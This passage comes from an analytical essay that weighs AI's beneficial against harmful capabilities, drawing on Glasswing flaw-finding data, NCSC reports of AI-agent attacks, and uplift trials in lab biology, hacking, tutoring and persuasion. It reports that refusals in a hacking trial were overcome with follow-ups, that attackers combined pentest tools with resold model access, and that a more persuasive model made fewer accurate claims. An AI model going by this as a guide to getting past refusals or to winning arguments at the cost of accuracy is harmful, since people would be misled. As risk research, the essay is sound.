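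Developers can reduce that problem by checking who their users are. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged its programmes for security professionals into three tiers of access in October 2026. Vetted teams can use its models with fewer safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Vetting separates users by identity, which a filter that checks only the request can't do, but it helps only defenders who apply and pass the checks.

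### Project Glasswing and the patching backlog

Project Glasswing gave defenders access to a very capable model. By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'.

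Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. People, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were serious. By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%.

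Anthropic gives three explanations for the low number. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Maintainers were also overloaded, partly because they were already receiving many worthless AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average.

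In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, called something about the data "fishy", and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details others would need to check it. He also rejected the widespread belief that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. That objection leaves open whether the model is better at exploiting flaws, which is where it improved most over Opus 4.6.

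Later counts support some of this criticism. Garrity, writing for the security company VulnCheck, twice examined Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it has disclosed, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (September 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (November 2026).

| Count in 2026 | Total findings | In the public ledger | Marked fixed | Fixed, as share of ledger |
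|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 26,153 | 2,736 | 202 | 7.4% |
| November | 37,966 | 7,349 | 217 | 3.0% |

The ledger grew by 4,613 entries between the two counts, but the number of fixes rose by only 15. The 90-day period had ended long before for the flaws that Anthropic reported by May, so it had become a much weaker explanation. By November, Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of the 37,966 findings, because people have to check each one first. The November figures therefore do not show that maintainers had ignored 99% of the flaws.

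The ledger may also be out of date. In September, Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings, more than twice as many as the ledger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives newer figures, which Anthropic published on 30 November. Of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, 629 had confirmed patches, or 12%, close to the share in May. The true number of fixes is uncertain by a factor of about three, but by every count maintainers have fixed only a small minority of the flaws.

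Some of the findings also matter less than Anthropic's totals suggest. Garrity found that, among flaws with ratings from both Claude and maintainers in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. By November, VulnCheck counted 1,654 findings marked as duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck sells information about security flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is disinterested, but these figures come from Anthropic's own records.

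The backlog of unfixed flaws reflects a shortage of people more than a difference between AI's ability to find flaws and its ability to fix them. Fixes come much faster when organisations can change their own code. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws through one of Anthropic's products. For open-source software, someone has to confirm the flaw, report it, agree on a repair and release it. Volunteers do much of that work, and their numbers don't grow when the model improves.

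Because of that gap, better search can still increase the danger. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of ten flaws, an attacker who finds eight has an average of 1.6 left to use if the defender also finds eight and fixes them all. If the defender has time to fix only two of its eight, the attacker has an average of 6.4 left. Finding the last two flaws would give the attacker two more to try but would not help the defender until it could fix more.

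So far, attackers seem to have used few of the flaws that Anthropic has made public. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knew of real attacks using only two of them. That is reassuring, though it can't rule out undetected attacks or attacks on flaws that aren't yet public.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

For most of 2026, defenders' use of AI was easier to see than attackers'. By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC's annual report in November described the same pattern. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 flaws had been patched in a single month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Experts had not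 yet seen exploitation rise as much as the number of flaws being found, but the NCSC expected many more incidents.

On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers using teams of AI agents against organisations in several sectors. The attackers ran these agents with software originally meant for authorised security testing, which they combined with cheap open-weight models or with access to closed models from illegal resellers. The agents were faster and searched more thoroughly than people working without such tools, and they cost little to run.

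This is evidence that harm is now rising along with benefit, as the real-world version predicts, but it can't show whether they are rising at the same rate. The agency's warning doesn't include a count of attacks to compare with the number of patches, and some of the increase may reflect greater attention to AI.

According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new. The attacks therefore also did not depend on the kind of skill that made Mythos Preview famous. An agent might find a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection in minutes, when it could previously have gone unnoticed for years. Thousands of patches for newly discovered flaws do little about a misplaced key. Record patching and rising attacks can occur together partly because they largely concern different weaknesses.

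The NCSC concludes that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. If that is right, the amount of harm currently depends more on how many organisations take basic precautions than on how capable the attackers' models are. But many organisations have neglected those precautions for years, and AI gives them less time to catch up. The conclusion also covers only attacks that the agency knows about. Today's AI agents are easy to detect because they generate so much activity, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be quieter. The agency would be less likely to learn of quieter attacks, so the share that good practice prevents could fall without the agency noticing.

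## What trials with people show about benefit and harm

The attacks that the NCSC reported in autumn 2026 rose as AI tools improved, but nobody can observe the same attackers without those tools to see how much the tools helped. An uplift trial makes that comparison on a small scale. Researchers randomly assign people to a group that can use AI or a control group with ordinary tools such as web search, and give everyone the same task. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. Random assignment means that the groups differ in talent and experience only by chance, so a large uplift is probably due to the AI.

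These trials come closer than benchmarks to testing the real-world version of the claim, that actual benefits and harms grow in step. A benchmark measures how well a model answers a tester's carefully written questions, while in a trial a person has to think of the questions, notice wrong answers, and act on correct ones. But a trial doesn't measure actual harm, which also depends on whether anyone wants to cause it and can get what they need. Most trials also test only one generation of models, so they can't show how fast the help that models give people is growing.

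### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience and attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They all had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to two groups. The control group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

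The laboratory was fully equipped, but the staff taught only safety and set a goal for each task. Participants had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The five tasks covered basic skills in molecular biology. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that can't reproduce on its own. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 76% of the time.

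Active Site gives the success rates for each task in its own summary:

| Task | With AI (%) | Internet only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82 | 78 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69 | 55 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 | 18 |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18 | 12 |
| Measuring RNA | 10 | 7 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On its own, that is weak evidence of an effect, since the AI group would do better on at least four tasks about 19% of the time if AI made no difference and the tasks were independent. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by 1.42. Under their model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).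 AI therefore probably helped a little, but not enormously.

### How much the result rules out

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had much less power than they intended. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the change. If AI had tripled the odds, the rate would have risen to about 17%, and the chance of detecting the change would have been 73%.

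The result still surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records. The median predictions were that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. Given the trial's size, the AI group's true success rate was probably no higher than about 13%, so 27% was far too high. But the forecasters also overestimated how many people would succeed without AI. Their predictions imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval for that ratio (0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong about how much AI would help.

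The models are also out of date. A trial co-author writes for METR that four new leading models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, so researchers can't easily run one for every new model. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. The forecasters expect 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. A trial of the same size would probably miss effects that small.

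Participants' conversations with the models provide some evidence about newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the DNA task for RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and later used those. Only 29 people used a combination in their final attempts that could have worked. The original count had made practical skill look like the main obstacle, because only 12 of the 56 finished the task.

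Of the 29 people who chose the right materials, 12 succeeded (41%), compared with 12 of all 56 (21%). The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with the right materials, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the difference suggests that bad advice from the models caused part of the apparent skill barrier. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift, even if AI is no better at teaching hands-on skills.

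*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where wrong advice also caused trouble. While the researchers were developing the study, one version of ChatGPT repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The researchers switched to another version for the pilot itself, in which ten novices attempted a three-day procedure. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

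### What a null result means for medicine

People who develop medicines also grow cells and assemble DNA. If AI barely helped novices learn these skills, it gave little help to either a would-be attacker or someone who wanted to become a laboratory technician. The result therefore counts against both large harms and large benefits from novices using mid-2025 models.

But benefit and harm may depend on different people. Trained scientists do most medical research, and they already have the practical skills that the novices lacked. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can judge a model's advice and ask better follow-up questions, which may be why other studies have found that AI speeds up trained researchers. A trial with novices can't measure that benefit, or how much AI would help a skilled person who wanted to cause harm. The METR article warns that trials with teams of experts will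 be much harder to run.

Researchers also disagree about how much protection a lack of laboratory experience provides. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that it is a weak defence against misuse. The Active Site trial partly supports them, because 55% of the control group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher. But over 90% of both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to practise.

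A large uplift in a laboratory might cause a proportionally smaller rise in harm. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeeded. Given that result, the median estimate for the chance of a very damaging human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk. These figures are only judgements, and the same people had already overestimated how well novices would do.

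### Tasks on a computer

AI helped novices much more in a study of biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult problems related to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also outscored experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

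This study had a weaker design than the laboratory trial. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did most of the question sets, alternating between working with and without AI rather than being assigned at random. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, were randomly assigned to do the coding tasks with or without AI.

Accuracy also started low, rising only from about 5% to about 17%, as the blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out. This 12-point gain is slightly less than the 13.5-point gain in growing cells in the laboratory trial. On the log-odds scale, which allows for different starting points, the gains are about 1.4 and 0.6, so AI helped more than twice as much on the computer tasks as on growing cells, the laboratory task where it helped most.

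The type of work is a more likely explanation for this difference than the age of the models, since both studies used models from about the same time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, cites the two studies as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. But the tasks differed in other ways too. Many of the computer tasks were questions that a model could answer outright, and models alone often scored higher than novices using them. A novice could do well on those tasks by passing on the model's answer, but could not do so in the laboratory.

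Hacking is a better test of whether AI provides a large uplift when a task is fully digital, because a complete attack takes many steps but can happen entirely on a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. All 157 participants attempted hacking challenges, and half could use AI. AI made no statistically significant difference to most of the results for complete attacks. On the easiest challenge, it raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI.

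RAND then gave the same challenges to newer models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands on a computer and act on the results. With models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge, each in under an hour. The total cost was under $20, and the instructions required no real knowledge of hacking. Participants in the earlier trial had used chatbots, so they had to understand the advice and carry it out themselves.

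This follow-up tested models rather than people and had no control group. Sperisen and colleagues infer that novices could now do the same, which is plausible because the researchers did little beyond giving simple instructions and restarting programs that got stuck. But nobody was defending the computers, and the study didn't measure how much AI helps defenders. It does show that a null result can go out of date within months, since tasks that were beyond nearly all the earlier participants became easy for an AI agent in that time.

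Persuasion is another digital task that AI can carry out without help, since it can talk to its audience directly. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in total. These studies show that AI can be better than human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. The same skill could help a health service encourage vaccination or help a fraudster deceive people.

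### AI tutors

Education provides some of the clearest tests of beneficial uses, because researchers can measure learning with examinations or grades. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results. In June, Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than students there typically learn in a year, and enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The stronger students gained most.

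In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low reported in August on a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who used the learning platform Khan Academy with an AI tutor made small gains, similar to those of students who used it without one. The students who had the tutor seldom used it, so the trial is better evidence of how hard it is to get students to use AI than of how well AI can teach.

Access to an AI tutor seems to have lowered students' grades at a large US public university. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates there in autumn 2025 (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The tutor used GPT-4o, an old model by then, and drew on materials chosen by the instructors. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the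 36th percentile. It also lowered participation in online course activities, such as discussions and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations.

The loss may be partly due to students using the tutor in place of activities that would have taught them more, although the trial didn't test this explanation separately. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11% involved practice or preparing for tests, and 0.7% asked for feedback on their own work.

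The loss is also less certain than one might expect from the number of students. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned the 30 instructors rather than individual students, so differences between a few instructors could have affected the result. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Other research supports the idea that how students use AI matters. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that AI improves students' work while they have access to it, but that results are mixed when they later work without it. AI tutors that guide students through reasoning looked more promising than general chatbots that give direct answers. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts two studies by one researcher. An AI assistant hurt college students'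 grades in the first, while the second hinted that a little AI-powered practice might help struggling middle schoolers with mathematics.

But none of the three tutor trials randomly assigned students to different ways of using the same tutor. The trials also differed in age group, country, subject and model, and any of these could explain part of the variation. The November update of Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies that can show cause and effect, up from 20 in March, but still warns against generalising from them to all US schools.

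### Designing proteins for laboratory tests

Scientists can get value from AI in a physical laboratory even when most of its suggestions fail. In November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which reports laboratory tests of new proteins designed to attach to particular targets. Many medicines work by attaching to a target in the body. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of attaching to five targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs attached, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

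A success rate of 11% can be very useful to a laboratory that can test many designs. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 30 would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that worked. A novice who couldn't make or test proteins would get nothing from the same designs.

OpenAI's tests show that a model's digital work can produce a physical result when skilled people and equipment are available. They don't measure uplift, because they did not compare scientists with and without the model. An earlier experiment by OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio also produced a physical result, with GPT-5 making a standard laboratory procedure more efficient over several rounds of real experiments. Neither result is yet a benefit to patients, since a protein that binds its target may still fail as a medicine.

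### Does it matter more what the task is for, or who does the work?

One reading of these results is that people get more from AI when the work is digital than when it is physical, and that the purpose of the work matters less. The trials support only part of this:

| Source | Task | Purpose | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Physical | Dual-use | No clear difference in completion |
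| Zhang and colleagues | Digital | Dual-use | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Digital | Attack | Mostly no clear difference |
| Google DeepMind | Digital | Education | Gain of 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Digital | Education | Small gains, similar to those without AI |
| Liu and colleagues | Digital | Education | Loss of 0.37 standard deviations |

The digital trials include both the largest gain and the only clear loss, so the difference between digital and physical work can't explain all the results. How much of the work AI can finish without a person seems to explain more of them. Digital work often produces larger gains because AI can do more of it alone. A model can answer a biology question, and an agent can now carry out a whole attack on an undefended computer. But a chatbot can only tell someone how to grow cells or break into a network, and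 no AI system can learn mathematics for a student.

This explanation is easy to fit to known results, so testing it requires new trials. It predicts, for example, that AI will help novices more in laboratories where machines do the physical work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes such a laboratory in Shanghai, where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations didn't measure how much the system would help a novice. Turner notes that such laboratories could make both useful research and risky work easier for people without practical skills.

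The evidence that a task's purpose matters little is weaker. The three education trials had widely different results, so a beneficial purpose doesn't guarantee a good outcome. But no trial in the table gave comparable people a beneficial task and a harmful one of similar difficulty. The laboratory trial can't separate the two purposes either, because its tasks serve both.

A person's purpose can also affect how much help they get, because models refuse some requests. In RAND's hacking trial, half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. In the computer-based biology study, however, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. The laboratory trial ran without the filters, so it shows roughly what people could do if the filters failed.

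If the amount of work AI can do alone matters most, benefits could come before harms in biology, because trained scientists can use better designs now, while novices still lack the skills to make them. That lead would shrink if automated laboratories became cheap and open to anyone.

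## What it would mean if one side stopped rising

If beneficial capabilities stopped improving while harmful ones kept growing, or the reverse, the equal-rate version would be false from then on. But test scores can give that impression when both are still improving. Once models solve nearly all of a test's items, the test has reached its ceiling and can't register further improvement. If the capability itself had plateaued, scores on harder tests would stop rising too.

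### Full tests and faulty tests

AI models solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, within 14 months of its launch. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems. Each writer spent a few weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch AI launched the test in July 2025, and Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model. That score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private, so a better model could solve only one more problem.

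Epoch AI had already built a harder test, described in its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The test has 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, chose them for their difficulty and importance. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

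The table shows scores on both tests. The GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro results come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Tier 4 version | Tier 4 (%) | Erdős problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5 | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0 | 0 |
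| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 90.2 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6 | 3 |

A test that is too hard also hides progress. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both scored zero on the Erdős problems, although they differed by seven points on Tier 4. Writing proofs in Lean also adds work that has little to do with having the right idea. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

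Mathematical progress continued after Tier 4 filled up, but Tier 4 scores could no longer show it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covered 372 open problems and that OpenAI's model had fully solved 63% of them.

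Faulty questions can also make scores level off below 100%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed seven others in June 2026. If the answer key had been wrong for all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%, and the best models would have seemed to stall there. Part of the jump from 38% to 83% may also come from these fixes to the test.

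A model's score also depends on how testers run it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar, game-like environments when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the setup also preserved its earlier reasoning.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level the test allows. If the scores are just as close but well below that level, they call it stagnated. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, but their index measures only how tightly the top scores cluster, so some of the 29 may be stagnated instead. Larger tests were less likely to look saturated, partly because small ones can't distinguish models whose abilities differ slightly.

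Models can also reach the maximum score on tests of harmful skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, it scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. Part of the perfect score may therefore reflect familiarity with published flaws, and the model still has plenty of room to improve.

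### How one ability can look like two

Suppose three successive models get these scores, in per cent, on three invented tests:

| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old benefit test | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| Harm test | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Harder benefit test | 10 | 25 | 45 |

The third row shows that benefit kept rising, and by more than harm, both in points (35 against 30) and in log-odds (2.0 against 1.25). A researcher with only the first two rows might conclude that benefit had stopped rising while harm doubled.

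Scores on the old test could have stopped rising at 95% because its answer key was wrong on one in twenty questions. If the models' ability on the remaining questions grew as much in log-odds as it did on the harder test, their scores on the old test would be 94.0%, 94.7% and 94.9%, which round to the numbers in the table.

If benefit had really stopped rising, the harder test might have given 10%, 11% and 10%. Even those scores would be weak evidence of a plateau if the test were short. With 100 questions, the difference between two scores near 10% has a standard error of about four points, so a small improvement could easily go unnoticed.

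Beneficial and harmful capabilities can also seem to separate when neither test has reached its maximum score, if one test measures single steps and the other measures whole projects. Suppose a harmful project needs ten steps in a row, and a model completes each step with probability p. If the steps are independent and any failure ends the project, the project succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Success on each step | Success on all ten steps | Steps completed half the time |
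|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |

If a benefit test scores each step separately, a rise in the success rate per step, p, from 95% to 99% looks like a small final gain in a nearly mastered skill. The same improvement raises the chance of completing the harmful project from 60% to 90%. The two curves have different shapes even though p determines both.

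The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). A model with step accuracy p can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. The paper also reports tests of models on a simple long task, keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list. GPT-5 could do more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet could do 432. If every step were equally reliable, those lengths would correspond to step accuracies of about 99.97% and 99.84%, a difference that a test of single steps would hardly detect.

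Real models can do worse or better than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues found that models answering without first reasoning at length became less accurate as the task went on, partly because seeing their own mistakes led them to make more. One of them, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 steps. Seeing earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned first. A model that notices a failure may also be able to try again. One independent retry at each step would raise an 80% per-step success rate to 96%, and the chance of finishing all ten steps from 11% to 66%.

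The harmful side can also be the one that appears to stop rising, because many beneficial projects are long. Developing a cure requires a series of successes, whereas a convincing scam message may require only one. Scores on a test of scam messages could then be near their maximum while the chance of completing a medical project was still rising from 60% to 90%. Current models seem to have room to improve at longer beneficial work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tested on tasks from its own work met the standard it expects of an employee.

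A fair comparison of growth therefore needs beneficial and harmful tasks of similar length. Measures without a maximum score also help, such as time horizons or an index that combines many tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on Epoch's combined index and a record 170 in mathematics. An index like this can keep rising as models approach the maximum score on individual tests, as long as researchers keep adding harder ones.

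### Persuasion as a possible plateau

Persuasion is a better candidate for a real plateau, because there may be a limit to how much any argument can persuade people. Early research seemed to fit this. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write messages on ten US political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The strongest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does both every time can't improve in that way.

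Those were single messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK and found that talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 percentage points to the change in people's opinions. Returns are therefore diminishing, since each further gain requires ten times as much compute as the last, but they have not reached a plateau. Among models that companies had already trained in their own ways, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 1.9, so it is unclear how much extra compute still matters for the strongest models.

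Later training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. On the overall trend, a gain that big would take about 160 times as much compute. A researcher who plotted persuasiveness only against model size could therefore see a near-plateau while developers were still making models much more persuasive in other ways.

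The more persuasive version of GPT-4o had a share of accurate claims 12.5 percentage points lower. Models were generally more persuasive when they made more factual claims in a conversation, but their accuracy tended to fall. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the false claims were a by-product and did not cause the persuasion. Another training method raised accuracy by 4.9 points without a clear effect on persuasion, so developers may be able to improve accuracy without making a model less persuasive. Accuracy in these conversations also depends on a model's propensity to be truthful, so a less truthful model is not necessarily less able to inform people.

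Evidence that AI can be more persuasive than people came later. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether models or people were more persuasive overall. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, while an earlier study had found no clear difference for older models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more.

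Most of that advantage seems to come from speed. When limited to messages of human length at human writing speed, AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive, so tripling the claims went with a gain of about four points. If that pattern continued, another gain of the same size would take about 114 claims, or eight a minute in a typical 14-minute conversation. Few people could take in that much, so AI may be close to the limit of what it can gain by making more claims.

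The two conversation studies also hint that progress is slowing, but they can't establish a plateau. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points on people's opinions. In the first two 2026 experiments, the average effect was 13.9 points, even though some of the models were newer. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for the best combination and the second is an average, and the studies used different issues and comparison groups. A better test would give successive models the same persuasion training and compare them on the same issues, with similar people and equally long conversations.

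Effects outside such studies may level off much sooner than persuasive skill does. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested an AI system that slipped arguments about universal basic income into people's conversations over eight weeks. A single open conversation about the subject had ten times as much effect. If people won't spend time on long political conversations with AI, a more persuasive model may change few additional minds.

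A limit on how far people can be persuaded would affect both beneficial and harmful uses. In the 2026 experiments, AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. It increased donations by 21 pence per person out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. If the limit depends on the audience, charities and propagandists could reach it at about the same time. But most of the evidence comes from politics, and fraud could have a different limit. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier studies mainly covered public policy with American and British participants.

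### Four cases

If harder tests confirmed a plateau, the value and danger of building a more capable system would depend on whether the beneficial or the harmful capabilities had stopped rising. Which side had stopped could also differ from one field to another.

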